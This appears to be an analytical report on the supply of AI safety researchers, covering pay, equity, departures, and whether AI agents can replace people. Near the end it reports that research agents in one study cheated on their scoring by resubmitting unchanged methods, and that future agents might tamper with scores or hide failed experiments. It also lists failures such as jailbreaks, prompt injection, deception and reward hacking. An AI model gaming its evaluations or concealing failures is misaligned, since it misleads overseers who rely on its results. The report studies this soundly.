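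Research managers are also scarce, although *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that a good one need not be a great researcher. That widens the pool of candidates, but 40 per cent of the MATS mentors who worked with a research manager thought the manager could have had more research experience. One person who has done the job for six groups argues that early-career researchers should try the job for three months. A manager can watch five mentors and their teams at once, whereas a researcher would need more than a year to take part in that many projects. If this experience prepares people to lead their own groups, research management could increase the number of future leads as well as help current ones.

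### Remote programmes and longer placements

Remote, part-time programmes such as SPAR can accept more people because they don't provide housing, offices or stipends. They can also use mentors who live far from London and the San Francisco Bay Area. They still need mentors' time, and it is unclear how much participants learn. Kidd expected the average SPAR participant to have much less research impact than the average MATS fellow. He acknowledged that other differences between the programmes could explain such a gap, and suggested comparing several programmes by following their participants for some years.

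Longer placements give juniors more time to develop and employers more time to judge them. According to Pivotal Research's *9 Weeks of Mentored AI Safety Research in London*, about 70 per cent of recent Pivotal fellows continued with funded extensions of up to six months. The share at MATS is similar.

But longer placements reduce the number of people a mentor can train. A mentor who supervises two people at a time can take eight a year for three months each, or two for a full year. In the model, year-long placements would produce more leads only if they more than quadrupled each junior's chance of becoming one. The trade-off is smaller in practice, because MATS mentors meet fellows less often during extensions. An extension may also suit a promising fellow who would otherwise leave research for lack of a job.

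Some employers instead asked MATS for shorter placements, suggesting four-week work trials that could screen four to five times as many candidates but would produce less research. A trial that short may show who can already work in a particular team, but it leaves little time to train anyone.

### Better references

Employers also wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering qualities such as independence, speed, communication and the ability to choose good research directions. This could help juniors whose mentors are less well known. If employers learned what a given score meant, it could also make them more willing to hire someone they have never worked with.

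Employers may learn less from a long form than they hope. MATS found that a single factor accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the variation in its existing mentor ratings, which cover four qualities. A mentor who thinks well of a fellow tends to give high marks for everything. Mentors could also give higher scores once they know that employers rely on the scores. A mentor could instead rank fellows against others they have supervised and describe what each did without help, which would be harder to inflate. Better references would reduce hiring mistakes, but they would not give a lead more time for the people hired.

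### New organisations

A researcher who starts an organisation becomes a research lead without waiting for a senior post elsewhere. Founders can hire people whom existing teams have no room to supervise, as Hobbhahn did at Apollo. Several incubators, including Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab and Halcyon Futures, now help people found AI safety organisations.

The risk is that people take charge before they are ready. Nanda has said that inexperienced researchers find it very hard to start a successful organisation and that frontier lab teams are often better places to learn technical skills. If an experienced lead leaves a team to found an organisation, that team also loses a supervisor, at least until it promotes someone.

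Data on the results are poor. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds no solid evidence that the field lacks founders, and suggests there may be enough potential founders but too little support for them. Its rough guess is that people start a few tens of AI safety organisations a year, and that perhaps only a few of these have much impact. Incubators could help by publishing how many of their organisations survive for three years, how many junior researchers each one trains, and how many of those researchers later lead research.

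## How far do better-paid capabilities jobs draw people away?

Frontier labs pay safety researchers about as much as most other researchers, so a safety researcher at a lab would usually earn little more by switching to capabilities work. The pay gap between the labs and other employers is much larger. Nonprofits, governments and universities can't give their staff shares in a fast-growing company, and those shares can be worth several times a salary.

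### What the jobs pay

OpenAI advertises identical salaries for some safety and capabilities jobs. *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, a job looking for ways that models could pursue harmful goals, pays the same as *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning*, a job training models to reason better. *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* and the capabilities job *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, Personal AGI North Stars* share a higher pay range. Google DeepMind also pays nearly the same for the job in *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) as for a senior research scientist in general.

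Anthropic is the exception. Its top salary for a *Research Engineer, Pretraining*, who works on the first and largest stage of model training, is $350,000 higher than for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026).

| Employer | Safety post | Base salary | Other research post | Base salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Misalignment Research | $295,000–445,000 | RL/Reasoning | $295,000–445,000 |
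| OpenAI | Agent Safety | $380,000–500,000 | Personal AGI North Stars | $380,000–500,000 |
| Anthropic | Alignment Science | $350,000–500,000 | Pretraining | $350,000–850,000 |
| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety and Alignment | $174,000–253,000 | Senior research scientist | $174,000–252,000 |

These are American salaries before bonuses and shares. The ranges are wide, and a higher ceiling may only mean that a team would hire more senior people. For example, the salary range for Google's *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* is $262,000 to $365,000, with a target bonus of 25 per cent.

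Anthropic seems to have raised its pay for alignment research quickly. A January 2026 copy of its job advert *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* gives a salary range of $315,000 to $340,000, and the midpoint had risen by 30 per cent by March. In January Anthropic was offering $340,000 to $425,000 for a job training large models, so alignment paid somewhat less then too.

A few people earn much more than the advertised salaries. Finance.ua's *Які зарплати отримують ІТ-фахівці, які працюють в Anthropic*, which summarises Business Insider's analysis of American visa applications, reports that two of Anthropic's technical staff had base salaries of $1.12 million and $1.38 million. The applications don't show what the two people work on.

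Public employers pay far less. The UK AI Security Institute has advertised technical posts at £65,000 to £145,000 a year. The main US federal pay scale was capped at $195,200 in 2025, and the NIH scale, which many American universities use as a minimum for postdocs, started at $62,232. Nonprofits set their own salaries, so one with generous donors might match a lab's base pay.

### What the shares are worth

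OpenAI gave its staff an average of $1.5 million each in shares in 2025, according to Wilkins's *Your Jaw Will Hit the Floor When You Find Out*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. That is more than three times the highest base salary for the misalignment post. The average covers about 4,000 employees in many roles, and a few very large awards could have raised it, so a typical safety researcher may have received much less.

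Anthropic's accounts show a similar pattern. Its share awards cost $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. The company had 5,300 employees by the end of September, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Dividing the cost among all 5,300 gives about $415,000 each for six months. The true average is higher, because the company had fewer employees in the first half and because the $2.2 billion excludes a large class of shares that staff will receive only if it goes public.

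Unvested shares make it expensive to leave an AI company. In April 2026 Anthropic arranged for employees and other holders to sell shares at $25.91 each. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives an assumed listing price of $74. Suppose a researcher has an award that was worth $1 million at the April price and vests evenly over four years. At $74 the award would be worth $2.86 million. If the researcher left halfway through, they would give up $1.43 million, or more than seven years' pay at a nonprofit salary of $200,000.

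Once people can sell their shares, the same wealth makes a low salary easier to accept. In 2025, Anthropic bought back shares from people who had worked there at least two years, up to $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Someone who had sold that much could work at a nonprofit for years without worrying about money.

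Anthropic's planned listing could show how strongly shares keep staff from leaving. IBTimes UK reports that some staff will be able to transfer 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day of trading and another 35 per cent after the company publishes its 2026 results. If shares are what keeps safety-minded people at Anthropic, more of them should leave for nonprofits soon after those dates.

### The bidding for researchers

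Competition for well-known researchers grew after ChatGPT's release and became much more intense in 2025. OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Google and xAI battle for superstar AI talent, shelling out millions* reports that people involved in recruitment told Reuters the competition had come to resemble the market for professional athletes.

Meta made the largest reported offers that summer, while building a new laboratory to develop superintelligence. News reports mentioned signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, both said that Meta was making such offers. According to 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Meta's spokesman Andy Stone denied that anybody had received a $100 million signing bonus and said that the figure combined different kinds of pay. The distinction matters because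 pay that is spread over several years and depends on staying is worth less than the same sum paid on the first day.

Meta's spending did not clearly enlarge its research staff. 宁 cites the data provider People in AI, which counted 778 research scientists who joined Meta in one year and 785 who left. By the same source's count, Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150 per cent, with a median tenure of only 0.8 years. Growth alone could explain that short tenure. If a team grows from 100 to 250 in a year, at least 150 of its members arrived within that year, so the median tenure is under a year even if nobody leaves.

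The bidding continued in 2026. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in May, and that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, announced in June that he was leaving Google for Anthropic. These moves strengthened Anthropic, but people who join a company known for safety don't necessarily work on safety research.

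Pay has also risen for less famous people, at least in China. 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* reports that ordinary model researchers now expect at least 2 million yuan a year (roughly $280,000), up from 1 million the year before. Doctoral interns in the most sought-after areas earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, whereas two years ago they typically earned 10,000 a month. These increases matter more for the supply of safety researchers than the offers to stars do, because far more people are choosing between ordinary jobs.

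### Losing people from the field or moving them within it

The field loses a safety researcher when a capabilities team hires one, but not when a lab's safety team hires one from a nonprofit. The nonprofit may then recruit a replacement from outside the field, which raises the total number of safety researchers by one.

The effect on the total therefore depends on whom the labs hire. For its Misalignment Research post, OpenAI asks for at least four years' experience in fields such as adversarial testing of AI systems or security research. Many people who meet that standard already work on safety. The Agent Safety post requires no previous safety experience, and OpenAI invites people who have only recently come to see safety as important. A machine learning engineer who takes that job adds to the field without having to take a pay cut.

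Moves within the field can do harm or good that a headcount doesn't measure. An independent group can't test labs' models if the labs have hired its best staff, and students lose a supervisor when a professor leaves. But lab researchers can study models that outsiders never see, so some people will do more useful work after moving.

Lab pay also raises costs for other employers. Coefficient Giving has advised its strongest grantees to ask for money for higher salaries, which suggests that nonprofits are already affected.

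### How far people will work for less

Many people work on AI safety because they think it is important, so employers can pay them less than they could earn elsewhere. Employers can hire the most committed people first, but to grow they need people who are less willing to give up income.

Suppose that 1,000 qualified people could earn $500,000 in capabilities work. Of these, 100 would accept a 60 per cent pay cut to work on safety, another 150 would accept 40 per cent, and another 300 would accept 20 per cent. If every safety employer pays all its researchers the same salary, the results are:

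| Safety salary | People willing to join | Total pay | Cost of each extra person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 100 | $20 million | $200,000 |
| $300,000 | 250 | $75 million | $367,000 |
| $400,000 | 550 | $220 million | $483,000 |

The last column includes the raises for people who would have worked for less. An employer could save money by paying the most committed people less, but those people would probably resent it.

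If capabilities pay doubled to $1 million, a safety salary of $400,000 would be a 60 per cent cut, and the number of people who would accept it would fall from 550 to 100. This estimate probably exaggerates the loss, because someone who can live comfortably on $400,000 may not care much whether the alternative is $500,000 or $1 million. People with children or debts might care more.

Higher pay can also change who applies. According to 新智元, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned staff that a growing number of people join for the money rather than the mission. The company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and more than five times as many by September 2026, so it has probably hired most of the committed people it could easily find. Recruits who come for the money may do excellent work, but they are more likely to leave if another employer offers more.

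Concern about safety can also lead people to capabilities work. Someone may join Anthropic's capabilities teams because they believe the world is safer if a careful company has the best models. Moral motivation then lowers the cost of hiring for capabilities work, as it does for safety research.

There is little direct evidence on how large a pay cut people will accept. The UK AI Security Institute employs over 100 technical staff on its pay scale, which suggests that a substantial group will work for far less than the San Francisco labs pay. But salaries are generally lower in London, and some of these staff may never have had an offer from a lab. The 30 per cent of MATS alumni who would have taken part without a stipend would have given up only a few months' pay.

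Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though he expected the refusal to cost him shares that made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it would not take back the shares. Very few people would risk so much, so the field can't expect to grow by recruiting only those who would.

### Who has left, and why

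OpenAI lost several of its most senior safety staff in 2024. The table shows what six people did next and the main reason each gave at the time.

| Person | Next step | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | independent work, then founded a nonprofit | had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly |
| Jan Leike | safety research at Anthropic | disagreed with OpenAI about priorities |
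| Ilya Sutskever | co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence | a project that mattered to him personally |
| John Schulman | alignment research at Anthropic | wanted to focus on alignment and do more technical work himself |
| Miles Brundage | independent policy research | wanted more freedom to publish |
| Lilian Weng | co-founded the AI company Thinking Machines Lab | wanted to do something new |

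None of them mentioned pay. Leike and Sutskever had led the Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. Leike said that safety had come second to new products and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Higher salaries would not have solved either problem.

People's stated reasons for leaving are imperfect evidence, since few announce that they left for more money. Senior staff at OpenAI also had valuable shares already, so pay mattered less to them than it would to a recent graduate.

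OpenAI lost more safety researchers through these departures than the field did. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that about half of the roughly 30 people at the company who worked on the long-term risks of advanced AI had left. Leike continued the same kind of research at Anthropic, while Brundage and Kokotajlo remained in AI policy and forecasting. It is hard to say whether Sutskever left the field, because his company aims both to build superintelligence and to make it safe.

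Other moves did take people into capabilities work. Schulman left Anthropic after about six months and joined Thinking Machines. Weng, who had led safety research at OpenAI, announced on 27 July 2026 that she was leaving Thinking Machines because of exhaustion. According to 新智元, news reports two days later said she was returning to OpenAI to lead research on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better ones. In 2025, three former employees of Epoch AI founded Mechanize, a company that makes training tasks for AI agents.

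Some people have moved from capabilities to safety. Sutskever was one of the most influential capabilities researchers before he shifted to safety in 2023. Schulman led much of the work that turned OpenAI's language models into ChatGPT before he moved to alignment.

A list of famous people can't show which flow is larger. Clay's study of AI safety fellowships gives a rough figure for juniors, finding about 4.5 per cent of former fellows at frontier labs outside explicit safety teams. Even if the true share were twice that, the field would keep far more fellows than it lost to the labs. But his data can't include people who took a capabilities job instead of applying for a fellowship, and the higher pay may affect them most. Some of the many machine learning researchers who support safety research but don't do it would presumably switch if it paid as well as their current jobs.

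### Hiring researchers to keep them from rivals

Companies may hire more researchers than they need because each one is then unavailable to competitors. *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* (Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti, 2025) models how this could work across the American economy.

In the model, an established company faces start-ups that could replace it by inventing something better. Each start-up hires one researcher and enters the market only if its expected profit is higher than the wage:

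chance of success × profit from success > wage

If success is worth $10 million, a start-up needs a 3 per cent chance of success to justify a wage of $300,000 and a 5 per cent chance to justify $500,000. An established company that raises the wage from $300,000 to $500,000 keeps out the start-ups whose chances fall between those two figures. It has to pay its own researchers more, but it is less likely to lose its business.

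Hiring researchers to keep them from start-ups works better when supply is inelastic, because most of the researchers an established company adds are then people start-ups would otherwise have hired. If higher wages attracted many people from other industries, there would be plenty left for start-ups that could afford them. The company also has more reason to hire defensively when new inventions are only slightly better than old ones, start-ups are inefficient at research, and entering the market is expensive.

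To measure the elasticity, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues linked American patents from 1970 to 2019 to the share prices of the companies that owned them. When the average value of patents in a research field rose by 1 per cent, the number of inventors applying for patents in it rose by 0.14 per cent. The figure was 0.17 up to 1995 and 0.07 afterwards. An elasticity of 0.14 would be very low for AI safety. Under the simple formula for how a budget divides between pay and people, doubling the budget would increase the number of researchers by only 9 per cent.

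But a patent's value differs from its inventor's salary. If a 1 per cent rise in patent value increased pay by only 0.3 per cent, the elasticity with respect to pay would be about 0.5. Inventors also change fields for many reasons besides money. The estimate is better evidence that researchers are slow to move between specialties than of how they respond to pay.

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues also found that in industries where established companies spent more on research, fewer new firms appeared, the established companies survived longer and productivity grew more slowly. These patterns were stronger where the supply of researchers was less elastic. They fit the model, but they don't show that companies hired people to block competitors, because a company that is very good at research would also spend a lot, survive long and discourage new entrants.

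Truth on the Market's *Gotta Catch ’Em All* raises a similar objection to a newer paper by Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian, which argues that large companies sometimes hoard AI researchers, keeping them idle so that challengers can't hire them. Wu and Qian's data show that one group of software companies kept more of its skilled employees after the US Supreme Court weakened patent protection. Truth on the Market points out that ordinary good management could explain this, and that the idle researchers and lost inventions come from the model's assumptions. Rob Seamans, a professor at New York University, described Meta's 2025 hiring as a defensive move, according to BambooHR's *What Meta’s free-agency frenzy means for the future of AI talent*, but an outside observer can't know the company's motives.

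Safety nonprofits recruit from the same pool as the labs, so they face the higher wage whatever its cause. A project that a funder values at $400,000 a year is worth doing if a researcher costs $300,000 but not if one costs $500,000. If labs raised wages that far, they would reduce the amount of safety research without intending to, since they have little reason to keep people away from nonprofits that don't compete for their customers.

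### The move from universities to industry

Universities have been losing AI researchers to companies for two decades. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported that almost 70 per cent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. They also found that companies were hiring eight times as many AI professors as in 2006.

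Schneier on Security's *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* (2026) argues that such pay threatens curiosity-driven research and independent criticism of the industry. It also questions the idea behind the highest salaries, that one brilliant person can replace a whole team, because teams do most of the important work in science.

AI safety may lose the most when professors take lab jobs, because they stop training new doctoral students who might have become safety researchers five years later. A lab's safety team gains someone at once, while the drop in new researchers appears only gradually. Professors who keep a university post, as Barak and Aaronson did when they went to OpenAI, prevent some of this loss if they still have time for students.

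Low pay may not be the main reason people leave universities. Companies also offer more computing power and access to the most advanced models. A foundation that wanted to keep a professor in academia might achieve more by paying for those than by raising their salary.

### Does high pay enlarge the pool?

High salaries in capabilities work could help safety in the long run by attracting more people to machine learning, some of whom later move to safety. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues model a version of this effect, in which higher wages today bring more people into research in future. In their calculations, the damage from reduced competition outweighs this benefit. That result concerns economic growth, so it doesn't settle the question for safety.

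There are two opposing effects:

change in safety researchers = growth in the machine learning workforce − fall in the share who choose safety

Let ε be the percentage rise in the workforce for a 1 per cent rise in capabilities pay, and let σ be the percentage fall in the share who choose safety. High pay helps safety if ε is larger than σ. Nobody seems to have measured σ. If it is 0.5 and capabilities pay doubles while safety pay stays the same, the results are:

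| ε | Machine learning workforce | Share choosing safety | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | −29% | −29% |
| 0.14 | +10% | −29% | −22% |
| 0.5 | +41% | −29% | no change |
| 1 | +100% | −29% | +41% |

Timing probably puts the field lower in this table. People can turn down a safety job as soon as they get a better offer, but a student drawn to machine learning by high pay may need years to become useful. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) makes the same point about the engineers and researchers who build the largest models. Their numbers respond little to pay in the short term because the skills take years to learn. The paper also notes that AI companies had begun to hire and train engineers with no AI experience, which would shorten the delay.

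The growth figures for 2022 to 2025 are weak evidence of how far capabilities jobs draw people away. The number of technical safety researchers roughly doubled even though capabilities pay rose steeply. However, the share of machine learning researchers in dedicated safety jobs did not clearly rise, although more funding and growing concern about AI should both have raised it. Higher capabilities pay may have held the share back, but a shortage of supervisors could have had the same effect.

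The larger pool helps only if people eventually leave capabilities work. Those who do can bring skills that safety organisations find hard to teach. 智能涌现 reports that researchers who change companies take with them detailed knowledge of what works in training large models, much of which never appears in papers. It quotes a recruiter who thinks only about 200 people in China could lead a large training run.

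A fall in AI investment could release many people from capabilities jobs at once. 宁 argues that today's salaries depend more on employers' cash than on researchers' abilities. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend over $700 billion on data centres and equipment in 2026, and Amazon plans to spend almost as much as its business generates in cash. If that spending fell, capabilities pay would probably fall too, and safety employers could hire people who had trained during the boom. However, much of the new philanthropic money for AI safety comes from shares in AI companies, so safety employers might have less to spend when good people became easier to hire.

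## Can AI agents make up for missing researchers?

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks such as writing code and running experiments, already do part of a safety researcher's job. This matters for elasticity because a funder can buy more of the agents' work without waiting for new researchers to finish their training.

Hiring more researchers from a small pool raises everyone's pay, but safety organisations buy so little of the world's computing power that doubling their purchases would hardly affect its price. Agents in one recent experiment cost about $4 an hour each, or $35,000 for a year of continuous work. If agents could do everything a researcher does, doubling research spending would roughly double the amount of research, even if the number of researchers didn't change.

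Two studies from summer 2026 give some idea of how much of the job agents can do. Both relied mainly on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but their results were very different.

### Experiments with a clear score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models.

| Failure | What the model does |
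|---|---|
| Sycophancy | agrees with a user's false belief |
| Jailbreaks | complies with a harmful request disguised to get past its safety training |
| Prompt injection | obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing |
| Power seeking | takes harmful or secret actions to gain an advantage |
| Deception | gives a false answer under pressure despite having the right one |
| Hallucination | makes claims that its source does not support |
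| Social bias | lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it does not know |

Five agents worked on one failure at a time, for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score from a separate program. For each of three to five standard tests, the program measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's performance and perfect performance the method closed. Chen and colleagues combined these results using a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the model's result on just one test. They also rejected methods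 that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

The agents found improvements for all ten failures. Their methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary of the research. The methods also helped on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers $150 an hour to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. The researchers averaged 2.5 years' experience in the field, and each had published on at least one of the ten failures. Their 30 ideas covered seven failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for 6.4 hours at $4 an hour each would cost about $130 in model time, not counting the chips used for training, compared with up to $1,200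 for one human idea.

Chen and colleagues warn against reading this as a direct contest, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. This was a severe handicap under the scoring, since a good idea could score zero because of a flaw on one test that a single trial run would have revealed. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. The agents made roughly 150 attempts at each failure, and because the scores were noisy, their best score was partly due to luck.

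For deception, the agents' lead depends heavily on which human result they are compared with. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans 20 per cent, but the human figure is an average of six researchers' ideas. The company also says that the agents' best method was 20 per cent better than the best human idea, which would put that idea at around 60 to 70 per cent. At least one researcher therefore came fairly close without running any experiments.

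Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human's idea, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. But people had already chosen the failures, the tests and the rules, which is much of what a research lead does, so the result is only weak evidence that agents don't need research leads. The agents also depended heavily on published research. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods used the same published technique, and in one trial, removing the initial literature review cut the score from 29 to 21 per cent.

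The research first appeared in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title refers only to "well-characterized" failures, which fits the evidence better. Where good tests exist, agents can already do a lot of work that junior researchers would otherwise do.

### Research questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a harder task, answering the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One paper, written partly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect that the data in a table differ from the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models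 and separate credit for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering. They fixed faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two complete papers, although 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors. But the researchers who ran the study rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six.

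The agents gave up on promising ideas too early. The one studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches in the first 14 hours, abandoned them all after weak tests, and spent most of the remaining time writing a paper arguing that nothing would work. Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning their experiments.

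A second attempt at the table question, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, went wrong in much the same way, though this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a small sample and that the graders knew an AI had written them. They also disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test several on more papers.

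The results probably differ mainly because of the task. In Chen's experiment, an agent found out within an hour or so whether an idea had worked. In Kirgis's, it had to decide what would count as a good answer and when to start again, the skills safety employers find scarcest in people. Kirgis's experiment also set a much higher standard. Few junior researchers could write an acceptable NeurIPS paper alone in six days, so the rejections don't show that agents are less useful than a new fellow.

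### Whom employers are hiring

The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 had already seen AI change their work, and some teams at frontier labs said their processes had "completely changed" in three years. They said senior engineers gained far more from AI tools than juniors, because seniors noticed when an agent's code was badly designed and told the agent what to fix. Juniors often accepted the code as it was, and someone had to rewrite it later.

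The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, and more people who can choose research directions and manage AI systems. Most of the technical organisations thought that researchers who invent new lines of work would become more valuable within two years. These are predictions, and MATS told a commenter that it had not formally checked how well its 2024 report on the same subject had held up.

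The share of juniors among Anthropic's new technical staff fell from 27 to 9 per cent between early 2025 and mid-2026, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, which describes a report co-written by two of the company's economists. About a third of Anthropic's machine learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI, according to Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%*.

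Anthropic still employs more juniors than before. Their share of its technical staff fell from 21 to 14 per cent, but the whole company tripled in size in a year. If technical staff also tripled, the number of juniors doubled. However, the number of juniors it hires each year would have fallen unless technical hiring at least tripled. These figures cover all technical departments, so safety teams may differ. Anthropic has also hired many safety researchers through its fellowship, which has grown over the same period.

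Data from the wider American job market are similar but harder to interpret. UA.News' *US developer job openings rise nearly 15% despite AI* reports that senior roles made up 71 per cent of the growth in software developer openings in the year to May 2026. It also cites a Stanford estimate that employment among early-career developers has fallen by 20 per cent since generative AI spread.

AI may not be the only reason hiring of young workers has fallen. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau study, found that it fell abruptly relative to hiring of older workers in the same industries when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT could not do a junior engineer's job then, so employers must have been reacting to something else or to what they expected AI to do later. The study attributes up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment to changes in monetary policy,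 though it found no evidence that these changes explain the rapid drop in hiring at the firms most exposed to AI.

### If agents replace juniors but not leads

Suppose agents can run almost any experiment but can't judge whether the result is worth having. Someone experienced then has to check their work, and the limit on research becomes:

lead's time per useful result = time to check one attempt ÷ share of attempts that are useful

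A supervisor who gives a junior two hours a week spends about 100 hours a year on that person. If the junior produces one useful result a year, the cost in the lead's time is 100 hours. Suppose that checking an agent's project takes 16 hours, and that the lead has 400 hours a year for supervision, enough for four such juniors:

| Share of agents' attempts that are useful | Lead's hours per useful result | Useful results a year |
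|---|---|---|
| 5% | 320 | about 1 |
| 16% | 100 | 4 |
| 50% | 32 | about 12 |
| 100% | 16 | 25 |

When few attempts succeed, agents take more of a lead's time than juniors do, however cheap the agents are. But 150 attempts take hardly any of the lead's time when a test can check them, as in Chen's experiment. A funder could therefore get more research quickly by paying people to build good tests. Cotton-Barratt (2026) makes a similar recommendation in *Three types of automated alignment work*. He expects AI to automate experiments fairly soon, which makes it more important to decide what they should measure. That decision is harder to automate because there is no clear sign of progress.

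Anthropic's staff already seem to have too little attention for all their AI agents. One engineer described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention", according to NDTV. Claude spends about 80 per cent of interactive sessions waiting for a person, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*.

In this scenario, research leads become more valuable because each one can direct more work. Employers would bid up their pay, so the funding elasticity of headcount could fall even while the amount of research rises.

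Employers who stop hiring juniors would also have fewer leads later. In the earlier growth model, if each lead takes on one junior a year instead of two, long-run growth in leads falls from 11.6 to 3.5 per cent a year. The first effects would take four years to appear. No single employer would have much reason to prevent them, since a junior it trains may later lead research somewhere else. Funders could pay for junior posts that employers no longer need in the short run. Juniors in those posts might learn more by checking agents' work with an experienced colleague than by running routine experiments themselves.

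### If agents can supervise as well

There are some signs that agents could take over part of a lead's job. In Kirgis's study, the AI reviewers found many of the real faults, and the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI can judge research better than it can produce it, developers could use its judgements to train better research agents. But both papers in the study were bad, so it is unclear whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

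Agents might also let each mentor take on more people, because junior researchers could ask an agent to look for bugs or criticise a plan before each meeting. Juniors who accept AI output too readily would still need someone to teach them when to doubt it.

If agents could supervise research reliably, the field could buy supervision at a nearly constant price and would be limited much less by a shortage of people. But it is hard to know when agents are reliable. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research involves vague tasks that are hard to check. Even agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone could make systematic mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice, and a developer could then wrongly conclude that a new model was safe.

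Some agents also cheat. Chen and colleagues used another copy of Claude to look for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the cheating affected the methods that Chen and colleagues reported. But the agents were not trying hard to hide it, and the researchers warn that a future agent could tamper with the scoring or hide failed experiments. Even if agents do nearly all the research, the field will still need people who can tell whether to trust the results.

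### Capabilities research speeds up too

Agents that run safety experiments can also run experiments to make AI more capable. Anthropic asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) whether AI could speed up alignment research as much as it speeds up the development of new models. Nobody appears to have measured both effects in a comparable way.

Cotton-Barratt argues that AI needs much the same abilities to automate experiments in safety research as in capabilities research. That would leave safety's relative position unchanged, at least for experimental work. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. The most serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so researchers would need many long and expensive runs to study them. If agents tripled the output of capabilities researchers but only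 doubled that of safety researchers, the amount of safety research relative to capabilities research would fall by a third, and safety would need 50 per cent more staff to restore the original ratio.

The balance would also depend more on who gets the computing power. Philanthropists can pay for many agents at $4 an hour, but they can't match what AI companies spend. A company could also move thousands of agents from capabilities to safety in a day, far faster than it could recruit or retrain people. Leike's complaint that his safety team at OpenAI struggled to get enough computing power suggests that companies won't necessarily do this.

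Outside groups may not be able to buy the best agents. Anthropic limited the ability of one of its strongest models, Fable 5, to do frontier AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues could not test it properly and were trying to arrange special access. Such limits may slow rival companies, but they could also leave safety nonprofits with weaker research agents than the labs use.
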